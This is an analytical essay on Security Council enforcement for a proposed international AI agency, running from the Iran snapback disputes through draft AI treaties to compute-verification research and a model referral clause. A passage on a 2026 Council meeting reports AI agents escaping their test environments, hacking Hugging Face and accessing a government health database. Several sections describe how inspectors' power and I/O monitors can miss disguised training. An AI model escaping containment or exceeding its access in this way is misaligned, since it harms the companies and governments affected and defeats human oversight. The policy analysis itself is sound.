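Thirteen of the fifteen members wrote to the Council's president, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, to oppose the move. According to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), he said on 25 August that he could take no further action because the members did not agree. He never submitted the draft that the rule required after a valid notification. The United States still asserted that the sanctions would return on 20 September, according to NIAC's *13 of 15 UNSC Members Reject US Snapback Attempt*. Almost no other government accepted this, and the Biden administration withdrew the notification in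 February 2021.

The Council had specified what followed a notification but not who would decide whether one was valid. It had made a similar omission over Kosovo and Iraq when, according to *Inspections and Their Enforcement*, it promised further measures without specifying who would determine that a breach had occurred. Any automatic rule needs someone to decide whether it has been triggered, and in 2020 that power fell by default to a Council president who held the post for one month.

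### The European use of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal, so they did not face the objection raised against the United States, which had left it. In the summer of 2025 they offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. They judged that Iran had not done so, and on 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

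The draft fell five votes short of passing, so the Western permanent members did not need the reversed veto. Their position was stronger than it looks from the rule alone because most of the elected members also voted against relief.

A week later Russia and China proposed extending the old arrangement by six months, to 18 April 2026, to leave time for talks. The same four members voted for the extension and the same nine voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Russia's delegate then said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

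Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal and argued that they had no right to use its enforcement clause. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. The British delegate answered that a participant's notification was "all that is required". She was right about the text, because the Council had only encouraged participants to try the deal's own dispute procedure first. The Russian argument has some force as a matter of fairness. In October 2023 the Europeans had kept missile-related sanctions that the deal required them to lift, and states often refuse to let a party enforce an agreement it has broken. But the Council did not make a participant's own compliance a condition in paragraph 11.

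The outcome of the dispute also determines whether Resolution 2231 is still in force. Paragraph 8 set the resolution to end on 18 October 2025, when the Council would also drop Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda. Paragraph 9 prevents both if the sanctions had already returned. On the Western reading they had, so they remain until the Council lifts them.

### How far the sanctions apply

The restored UN measures are meant to freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. The EU and the United States also have their own sanctions, but Russia and China, which were among Iran's most important partners, reject the UN measures.

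The Council's own supervision never started. Snapback revived the mandate for a panel of experts to report violations, but Council members had to approve the experts by consensus. Secretary-General Guterres proposed candidates, but the Council did not approve them and went a year without a panel (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The vetoes of September 2026 then ended the mandate.

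France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. According to the Associated Press, one possibility is a monitoring team that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States would run outside the UN. Governments did something similar for North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring sanctions there in March 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, though Russia and China are unlikely to trust it.

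Snapback stopped Russia and China from preventing the sanctions' return, but it gave them no reason to apply the sanctions and left them able to obstruct the supervision. The drafters of 2015 could have made obstruction harder by appointing the experts in advance, or by making the IAEA and the Secretariat responsible for reports, but they could have done little to make Russia and China apply the sanctions. The sanctions also did not bring the inspectors back to Iran's bombed sites, although a war makes it hard to judge what they might have achieved in calmer conditions.

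### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Resolution 2231 covered only Iran, but Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, had earlier proposed a rule for every state. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) announced his proposal in January of that year, shortly before the IAEA Board first reported Iran to the Security Council. Under the proposal, the Council would adopt a general resolution that fixed three steps in advance for any state the agency found in noncompliance.

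Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards: Dealing preventively with non-compliance*, included a full draft:

1. When the IAEA reports a state, the Council obliges it to give inspectors wider access if the agency asks for it. Inspectors could see people, documents and sites, including military ones, within 24 hours, and could record interviews.
2. If the Director General cannot report full cooperation within 60 days, the Council orders the state to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research.
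3. If the state still refuses, the Council orders all countries to stop supplying it with military equipment and to end military cooperation.

After that, the Council would decide on further measures in the ordinary way. Goldschmidt chose the military penalty because it would hurt a government without hurting its population. He included the first step because the Board can ask a state for more access than its safeguards agreement provides, but only the Council can make that request binding.

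The draft was less automatic than its reputation suggests, because at each step the Council "shall forthwith adopt" another resolution, which a permanent member could veto, as happened over Syria. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, later made this limit explicit, describing a version that leaves the level of sanctions open and lets the permanent members keep their veto. He expected an early vote to make sanctions more likely, not automatic. The measures would have been automatic if the general resolution itself had ordered them to take effect when a report arrived.

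In his 2008 paper, Goldschmidt argued that with his resolution in place, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003, when Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz, because suspension and cooperation would no longer have been bargaining chips. It seems at least as likely that the Board would still not have reported Iran. The Board avoided the word "noncompliance" in 2003 because of what might follow from it, and fixed penalties would have given hesitant governments another reason to avoid it.

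Christopher Ford, an American official who attended the Board's 2003 meetings on Iran, raised a version of this objection in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (2009). He found no persuasive legal reason why the Council could not bind itself in advance, but argued that under a truly automatic rule the Board would in effect make the Council's decisions on sanctions. He had seen the Board become bitterly political over merely reporting Iran, and did not expect it to become less so with more power.

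Ford was even more doubtful about a plan by Bennett Ramberg, another former American official. Ramberg wanted a fixed timetable to begin once a violator had refused to correct its breach: a demand in the first week, an end to all trade in the third, an end to commercial flights in the fifth, a blockade in the seventh and military action in the ninth. Ford pointed out that a state could halt the timetable by opening the site that inspectors had caught it hiding, while continuing its other secret work. He thought that only modest steps, such as extra inspection rights, had any chance of Council approval.

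### Why the Council did not adopt it

No permanent member seriously pursued the proposal. In September 2009 the Council adopted Resolution 1887, which stressed that noncompliance should be brought to the Council's attention but specified no consequences. Goldschmidt was still arguing for the general resolution nine years later.

*Looking beyond Iran and North Korea for Safeguarding the Foundations* (2011) makes a good argument that governments should find it easier to agree on penalties before a crisis, because a "veil of ignorance" would hide which states the rule would later affect. But the permanent members had a good idea which states those would be. They knew which governments they protected, and Russia and China were already resisting stronger measures against Iran and North Korea. Ford asked why they would give up vetoes that they were using.

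The five permanent members also had less to fear from Goldschmidt's rule than they would from a similar one on AI, yet they did not adopt it. The rule covered only states without nuclear weapons, so it could have hurt their friends but not them.

### Penalties an agency can impose alone

The IAEA can end assistance, recall equipment or suspend membership rights without asking the Security Council. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's recommendation.

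On 10 June 1994 the Board suspended all assistance to North Korea except medical aid. North Korea left the agency three days later. It had little use for the aid, and after leaving it had no other membership benefits to lose. In March 2007 the Board cut 22 of its 55 aid projects in Iran, in line with the sanctions the Council had imposed the previous December, but Iran kept installing centrifuges. Recalling equipment would have achieved no more, because Iran had obtained its first centrifuge technology from a smuggling network and was building its own machines.

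These penalties hurt a state most when it depends on the agency, and a state with a secret weapons programme has usually avoided depending on it. Losing voting rights affects such a government even less, as Syria's case at the OPCW showed.

A penalty can also harm the agency if the target has a powerful ally. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the IAEA's General Conference suspended assistance to Israel, and the following year it rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and withheld its contributions until the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. An AI agency that depended on American money could face the same response if it penalised an American ally.

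Goldschmidt proposed a stronger form of recall for states that leave the NPT after a violation. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, they would have to surrender all the materials and equipment they had received under safeguards. That would at least stop a government from joining a treaty to obtain technology and then leaving with it.

### Which penalties could work for AI

Chips are the most promising equivalent of nuclear assistance, because most countries cannot make advanced ones. American companies design many of the best, and a Taiwanese company that depends on Dutch machines manufactures most of them. The supplier countries could promise in the treaty to stop deliveries as soon as the agency certified a simple fact, such as that an inspector had been locked out or that a large number of chips were missing. They would need no Council vote and no finding about the receiving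 state's intentions. Deliveries would resume when the inspectors got in or accounted for the chips.

Such a rule could deter a country that planned to keep buying chips for years, but it would not stop a training run that might take three days on chips already installed. To stop that, manufacturers would have to build chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed every few weeks. This would resemble snapback, since the penalty would take effect unless someone acted to prevent it. But governments would worry that a rival or hackers could use the licences to switch off their hospitals and banks. The United States and China would almost certainly refuse to give foreigners the power to shut down their data centres.

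Halting deliveries would also work poorly against China, because the United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in 2022. The treaty would first have to give China reliable access to those chips. Halting deliveries to the United States would require the cooperation of Taiwan, which is not a UN member and relies on American protection.

Losing access to shared computing would be an even weaker penalty. If the agency's members ran a joint data centre and excluded violators from it, a university in a small country might suffer badly, but a state with 100,000 chips of its own would hardly be affected. As with ending nuclear aid, the states most able to break the limit need the help least. Any exclusion should spare medical and safety research, as the IAEA Board spared medical aid in 1994. The agency should also keep warning violators about dangerous model behaviour, since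 withholding those warnings would endanger everyone else.

### Getting the permanent members to agree

Snapback left the veto legally intact. Sievers and Daws point out that the Council adopted it as part of a substantive resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed, as it could any later version. They were answering Bolton, who had warned in 2015 that others could use the precedent against the United States. Doing so would require the United States to vote for a new resolution or abstain.

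In 2015 the five permanent members had unusually good reasons to agree to the rule. It applied only to Iran, lasted ten years, and could restore only sanctions that all five had already voted for. They also got a nuclear deal in exchange, and they added in paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231 that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state.

An AI agreement would reverse most of these conditions, because the United States and China would be the states that most needed restraining. Each would have to accept penalties that its rival could trigger. As a permanent member, the rival could then veto any resolution to lift them, so a false accusation might do lasting damage. Baruch's 1946 demand that no veto protect violators met much the same resistance, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was still building it.

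The two governments might still accept such a rule if each wanted the power to use the rule more than it feared being penalized under it. Their best opportunity to agree would be before they sign the treaty, when each can make its consent depend on the other's. They would probably insist that the agency confirm the facts before any penalty began, and that the penalty lapse after a few months unless the agency confirmed them again. Even then, a resolution could not make either government obey. Russia and China have shown over Iran that a permanent member can deny that an automatic penalty has taken effect.

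Automatic Council sanctions are therefore more realistic for countries without a veto, though a permanent member may still resist them to protect an ally. For the United States and China, the treaty could instead let each suspend a matching obligation when the agency confirms a breach by the other. For instance, if one barred inspectors from a data centre, the other could bar them from one of similar size until the first let them back in. This would need no Council vote, but inspectors would lose access to two data centres.

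## What proposals for an international AI agency say about the Council

Several of the AI treaties that researchers and campaigners have drafted since 2023 mention the Security Council, but none contains a complete referral clause. The two most detailed drafts cap the number of operations a company may use to train a model and set how many hours a government has to open a building to inspectors, but each gives the Council a role in only one line.

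### A duty to report suspects

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the Security Council a larger role than the later drafts do. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Article II.5 would require each party to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats, and report to the Council any "individual or group" it suspects of developing or using a highly dangerous AI system, or of trying to.

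The treaty would require states to report to the Council on suspicion alone. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state has to find a breach before it can complain, and it may then decide not to. But the treaty's clause covers individuals and groups, not states, so a government would mostly be reporting companies and people on its own territory, where it does its monitoring. The United States, for example, would have to tell the Council, including China, that it suspected an American company. Few governments would do that willingly, and the treaty provides no inspectors to detect unreported cases.

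Article VIII separately requires parties to report another government's "suspected noncompliance with the Treaty", but it doesn't specify who should receive the report. The article also creates a hotline between national leaders, which may be the intended channel. Parties handle disputes about the treaty through negotiation or another peaceful method they choose.

Article II.5 sets no deadline, requires no evidence, and does not define "highly dangerous". The treaty does define "dangerous" systems, but so broadly that the term covers any AI posing severe risks to national security. In practice, each government would decide for itself what to report.

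The agency would not exist at first and might never be created, because Article VI of the proposed treaty only obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith to create one. Once created, it would verify compliance and adjust the thresholds. The nuclear powers have had an obligation to other NPT members to negotiate disarmament in good faith since 1970, so such a promise can go unfulfilled for decades. Until the agency existed, the Council would receive accusations that no independent body had checked, as it did from Russia in 2022.

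Miotti relies on national governments, not the Council, to stop a training run. Article IV requires each government to prepare and test a plan for halting a run before it crosses the threshold or immediately afterwards. This is the right choice because a government can cut the power to a building on its own territory in minutes, but such a plan won't stop a run that the government itself is behind.

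### Fifteen seats and no veto

A second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency immediately. Its drafters acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

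The agency's governing board, called the Executive Council, would have fifteen members. Five seats would belong to the permanent members of the Security Council, and the other ten to elected members serving two-year terms. The proposal copies the Security Council's composition but leaves out its veto. Each member would have one vote, and a simple majority could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Eight members could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over that government's objection.

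A permanent member might accept majority voting inside an AI agency. In 1946 the Soviet Union did not object to majority voting inside the proposed atomic control agency, only to majority votes on punishment. But a simple majority in the AI agency could also find a violation and require a state to give up AI hardware, which a permanent member would find much harder to accept.

The draft has short deadlines:

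| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Admit inspectors after a call for a challenge inspection | 24 hours |
| Acknowledge another party's complaint | 36 hours |
| Explain the activity complained of | 5 days |
| Seek consensus on a change to the technical limits before voting | 24 hours |
| Rule on whether a state has violated the treaty | No deadline |

The missing deadline matters most, because the IAEA Board lost most of its time in Iran's first case before it made a finding. A large cluster might also finish a forbidden run in less than the five days allowed for an explanation. A government could ask for an inspection without waiting for the explanation. While inspectors waited to enter, officials could watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. But the inspected state must approve the inspection team's members, so it could delay the inspection by objecting to names unless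 it had accepted a list in advance.

If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI allows it to require more monitoring, order the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The article does not list a report to the Security Council.

The draft reserves seats for the Security Council's permanent members, but otherwise mentions the Council only in Article XII, which covers Protective Actions, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Outside emergencies, a state must first try other approaches, "such as, but not limited to" trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Because these are only examples, a state could impose a few visa bans and then attack without going to the Council. In an emergency, it would not have to try any other approach first. Any appeal would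 come from a government, because the draft does not require the agency to send the Council its finding or its evidence.

### From fifteen members to two

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a reworked version of this text in November 2025. It keeps the deadlines and the wording on Protective Actions, but the agency's Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as its only members. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that the council might never have any others. Both countries would have to agree to every decision, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. The new version drops the annual conference of all parties.

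The two governments would also do much of the checking. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, anywhere in the coalition, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. In the earlier draft, approval was automatic if the agency did not respond within thirty days. The staff would have to give all the information they collected to both governments, for use in separate American and Chinese verification efforts.

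Scher and colleagues defend the change on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent. They have a point, because the United States and China would be more likely to join a body in which nobody could outvote them. But the Executive Council could never find either of them in violation, or order an inspection of either, without the accused government's consent, so the agency could be blocked by the same kind of veto that blocks the Security Council.

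The draft relies on rival governments to monitor each other instead of involving the Security Council. Each government would use its own intelligence services and the agency's data to judge the other's compliance. The American and Soviet missile treaties that the draft cites as precedents also left each side to verify the other's compliance, and they did not need the Council to do so. Leaving the Council out may therefore matter little in a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

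Other countries would lose more under the new version. The earlier draft required the agency to give every party enough information to judge for itself whenever the agency concluded that declared training broke the treaty. The new version guarantees that information only to the two leading governments. If Brazil or Japan wanted to bring an American violation to the Security Council, it might have no evidence.

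The appeal to the Security Council is still fourth on the list of steps before force. In a note on dispute settlement, Scher and colleagues write that the Executive Council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated" to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The note is commentary, not treaty text. The United States and China would both have to agree before the Executive Council escalated anything. In the note, they also attribute to the OPCW's Executive Council a referral power that Article XII of that convention gives to the Conference.

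MIRI's summary describes the rule on force more strictly than the treaty does. The summary allows states to use force only in emergencies or "after exhausting the alternatives". Under that rule, states would have to appeal to the Security Council first in every case that could wait. The treaty requires only that some other approach come first. The stricter version would be better, though a state that expected a veto could meet the requirement with an appeal it knew would fail.

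### Agencies modelled on the IAEA, and plans without one

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. He based it on the IAEA's bargain, in which countries share the benefits of a technology and accept checks against its use for weapons. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, borrows the IAEA's referral step more directly. He doubts that restricting the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would make the world much safer, so he wants an international body to monitor chips instead. The chips would produce signed records of how much computation they had performed.

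Under Gomes's plan, a first violation would lead to compulsory correction and closer monitoring. If the violation continued, the offender would lose its certification and some access to computing systems inside the scheme. "Serious or repeated violations" would go to a "multilateral enforcement body". Gomes compares this with the IAEA Board's reports to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but the threshold is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention's, since the IAEA Board must report any noncompliance it finds. He does not name the enforcement body or specify who would decide on a referral. If he means the Security Council, enforcement would be subject to the veto, while a new body would need governments' agreement, which may be as difficult to reach as agreement on the agency.

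He is clearer about the consequences. Participating states could restrict exports and cut off the offender's access to shared computing, though he acknowledges that these measures depend on governments, as nuclear export controls do. Chips would lose some capability if they missed a scheduled check-in, with no need for a referral.

Other proposals leave enforcement for later. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered an international agency in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. It thought governments might one day need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. For now, it recommended lighter bodies, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

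The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, published a proposal the same year for a framework convention. In such a treaty, states agree first on broad aims and add detailed obligations later in separate protocols, as they did on climate change. The proposal lists nine possible protocols, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). A framework convention might be signed sooner than a detailed treaty. But states can usually join one without joining every protocol, and those most likely to need enforcement would have the most reason to stay out of an enforcement protocol. A referral clause should therefore be in the main treaty. Villalobos and Maas, legal researchers whose work the review covers, similarly advise specifying verification at the start.

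Scholefield and colleagues also propose a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit any model above a threshold and decide whether its development had to stop. Governments would enforce those decisions, but the proposal has no further step if a government refuses to restrain its own company. An earlier plan by Trager and others, which they also review, does include one. An International AI Organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions would not need a Security Council vote and could hurt a country that sells AI abroad, though they would hurt the United States and China least because those countries have the largest domestic markets.

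| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Role of the Security Council | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Suspicion that a person or group is developing or using highly dangerous AI | Each government | Receives the report | National plans for halting a training run |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A violation, or credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | A majority of fifteen members; any party for Protective Actions | A state may appeal to it before using force | Sanctions, sabotage or military action |
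| Scher and colleagues | The same | The United States and China together; any party for Protective Actions | The same, with escalation mentioned in a note | The same |
| Gomes | Serious or repeated violations | Not specified | Possibly the unnamed enforcement body | Export controls and loss of shared computing |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A model with unacceptable risks | National AI safety institutes | None | Enforcement by each government |

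### Self-help and the Charter

The clause on Protective Actions is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids the use of force against another state. Without the Council's authority, the main exception is self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to begin. A training run is not an attack, and the finished model might be years away from being able to harm another country. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by Kofi Annan considered more distant dangers and concluded that a government with good evidence for preventive military action should take that evidence to the Security Council.

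Both drafts cite Article 51 and "longstanding precedent" to support pre-emptive action. But in one of the best-known precedents, the Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor.

The treaty could not make such attacks lawful, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter obligations priority over its obligations under other treaties. The problem is clearest for countries that never joined or have withdrawn, because Article XII would apply to them without their consent.

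The drafters have a better argument about members, because a state can consent to foreign forces on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but the Union's heads of state make that decision together. Under the AI drafts, a single government could act on its own view of what counts as "credible evidence", and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. In the two-member version, if the United States or China were the attacker, the review would also need that country's consent.

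The definitions make the power wider than it first appears, because both drafts presume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. Training for DeepSeek-R1 exceeded those limits, so a company that trained a similar model without permission would expose its country to action under Article XII, although the attacker could use only necessary and proportionate force. Members also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate for it. A nuclear-armed government would be very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its data centres.

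Scher and colleagues reply that states will act to protect themselves regardless of a treaty's terms. Similar agreements leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues prefer to state it because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can set conditions. Under their rule, a state may use force only as a last resort, and it must limit harm to civilians, take no territory, and publish its target and the conditions under which it will stop. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act.

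The conditions are worth having, and the prediction about how states behave is probably correct. Article 2(4) would not stop a government convinced that a rival was days from building something that would kill everyone. But a treaty has to work among governments that disagree about how near that danger is, and one may see an emergency in what another considers an ordinary product launch.

The draft's precedents are weaker. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the Charter as a case where international law codifies protective action, but Chapter VII gives that power to the Security Council, not to individual states. Their other examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025. These show that states use force without the Council's permission, but not that the law allows it. They are also awkward models for an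 agreement that depends on inspection. UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq after the 1998 strikes, and more than a year after the 2025 attacks the IAEA still could not check the bombed sites in Iran.

A treaty could keep most of the conditions without claiming to authorise force by leaving self-defence to the Charter and requiring any state that invoked it to give the Council its evidence at once. Article 51 already requires states to report self-defence measures to the Council immediately, but neither draft repeats this duty.

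### What governments have told the Council

The United States has openly opposed this kind of agency. At a Security Council debate that South Korea convened in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

France brought the subject back to the Council on 23 September 2026, during its presidency. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government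 database of health statistics.

France argued that AI belongs before the Council because it spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. This argument is cautious and a good one for anyone drafting a referral clause, because the Council treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to peace in Resolution 1540. The Council has no comparable resolution about losing control of AI, so a report that a model can help to make a pathogen would fit existing practice better than a report that a model evades its developers.

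Kratsios answered that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China instead called for shared global governance. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. But its support for global governance in general does not commit it to admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two governments as still divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market.

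The experts and executives who briefed the Council asked for more than the American government would accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came nearest to describing an agency's work. He wanted systems that would let states assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments, and a way to notify governments of incidents that affect global security. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing threats. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making it compulsory to share the full records of what AI agents do.

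Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting one. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he also called for frontier AI to be licensed. In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked the Council to enforce an agreement. A shared definition would still help a future agency, because its board could not refer a case quickly if its members were arguing over whether an incident had occurred.

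The United States does not oppose every agreement. The Center on International Cooperation notes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. This is closer to the two-member coalition that Scher and colleagues propose than to an agency with a fifteen-member board, although exchanging news of accidents is a much smaller commitment than letting inspectors approve training runs. A separate agency might eventually grow out of such a deal. If so, the two governments would probably write its link to the Council themselves and would have little reason to make it strong.

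Secretary-General Guterres made a broader proposal on 24 November 2026, at a Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. He called for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, and for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted governments to cooperate on this through two existing bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

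The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The Panel has forty experts who assess the evidence on AI, and the Dialogue gives every government a place to discuss policy. Their mandate covers only non-military AI. Neither can inspect a data centre or find that a state has broken a rule.

The Panel can nevertheless do part of an agency's work. Shortly before Bengio, its co-chair, addressed the Council, the Panel published a detailed account of the break-in at Hugging Face. This gave Council members a technical description of an AI incident that did not come from one of their own governments. However, the Panel has no right to demand a company's records, and a firm or government with something to hide could decline to provide them.

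## A worked draft of a referral clause for an AI agency

Unlike the UN's scientific panel, an AI agency could have the right to demand records and enter buildings. Referrals would still depend on the agency's evidence, so a drafter needs to know what inspectors could establish about chips and training runs before deciding what should trigger a referral to the Security Council.

### What inspectors could establish

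The most certain findings need the least technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in declared data centres immediately, while most of the other methods they review need years of development. An inspector needs no instruments to record that guards refused her entry.

Finding an undeclared cluster is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, so satellites would find most such sites if nobody hid them. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. If a government conceals its site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

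Sales records help locate chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million missing, enough for thirty clusters of 10,000.

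Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looked for much smaller sites in American electricity data. With cooling, sixteen H100s use about as much power as twenty households, and they run day and night, so a site with its own meter would stand out. A violator could instead put each site behind the meter of a large factory, but would need about 130 such sites to reach 10^26 FLOP within two years. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would then give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The method needs accurate grid data, which a government running the hidden cluster would be unlikely to supply.

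Inspectors at a declared data centre have to work out what its chips are doing. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the building's supply that looks for this rhythm. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute readings. At that rate, a data centre doing no training would set off the alarm about three times a day. Judging a whole day's readings together cut false alarms to one in a thousand, and the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of runs using the best disguise the researchers found. Other computing work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

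Tests on a real chip gave better results but exposed a weakness. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, recorded the permitted work, and flagged anything that looked different. This caught at least 99.9 per cent of the hidden training. But inspectors would have to make the first recording on the operator's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely, without any sign that it had failed.

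Power readings are even less useful for measuring how much hidden work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used tests on older A100 chips to calculate that, in the worst case, these readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. Re-running the declared work under the tightest restrictions reduced the figure to 5.9 per cent. If that share applied to 10,000 H100s, inspectors still could not rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP over about twenty days.

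Inspectors also need to check sensitive data without reading it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would hold only the hashes and could later require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. The devices would not reveal a forbidden run as long as the model stayed inside the building.

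Mutual secrecy has already worked in a test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, ran confidential test questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an encrypted chip, so the testers never saw the model's weights and Google never saw the questions. The secrecy depends on the chip maker and the cloud company not colluding, and China might not trust two American firms on this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that such protection did not yet work across several chips at once, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

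For now, an agency could certify within a day that its inspectors had been refused entry, and it could count the chips once they were inside. But it could rarely prove how much computation a hidden cluster had already performed.

### The draft

The text below is an original illustration that no government or organisation has proposed. It assumes a governing board of about thirty-five members and a treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP.

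> **Article X. Referral to the United Nations**
>
> 1. *Triggers.* The Director General shall begin a referral when inspectors report that (a) a party has exceeded a limit in this treaty or holds at least 1,000 undeclared AI chips; (b) a party has refused or obstructed an inspection for 24 hours; or (c) five days after asking a party for help, the agency still cannot verify where that party's chips are or how the party uses them.
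>
> 2. *Evidence.* A report under 1(a) requires reasonable grounds to believe that the breach occurred, based on at least two independent kinds of evidence. The inspectors' signed record is enough under 1(b) and 1(c). Every report shall state how certain the staff are and include any evidence in the party's favour.
>
> 3. *Notice and vote.* The Director General shall send the report to all parties on the day of the trigger. Within 72 hours the board shall decide, by a majority of members voting, whether the facts amount to noncompliance. The accused party may speak but may not vote.
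>
> 4. *Default.* After 72 hours the Director General shall send the report, with any finding, to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board may delay this once, for up to seven days, by a vote of two thirds of all members other than the accused.
>
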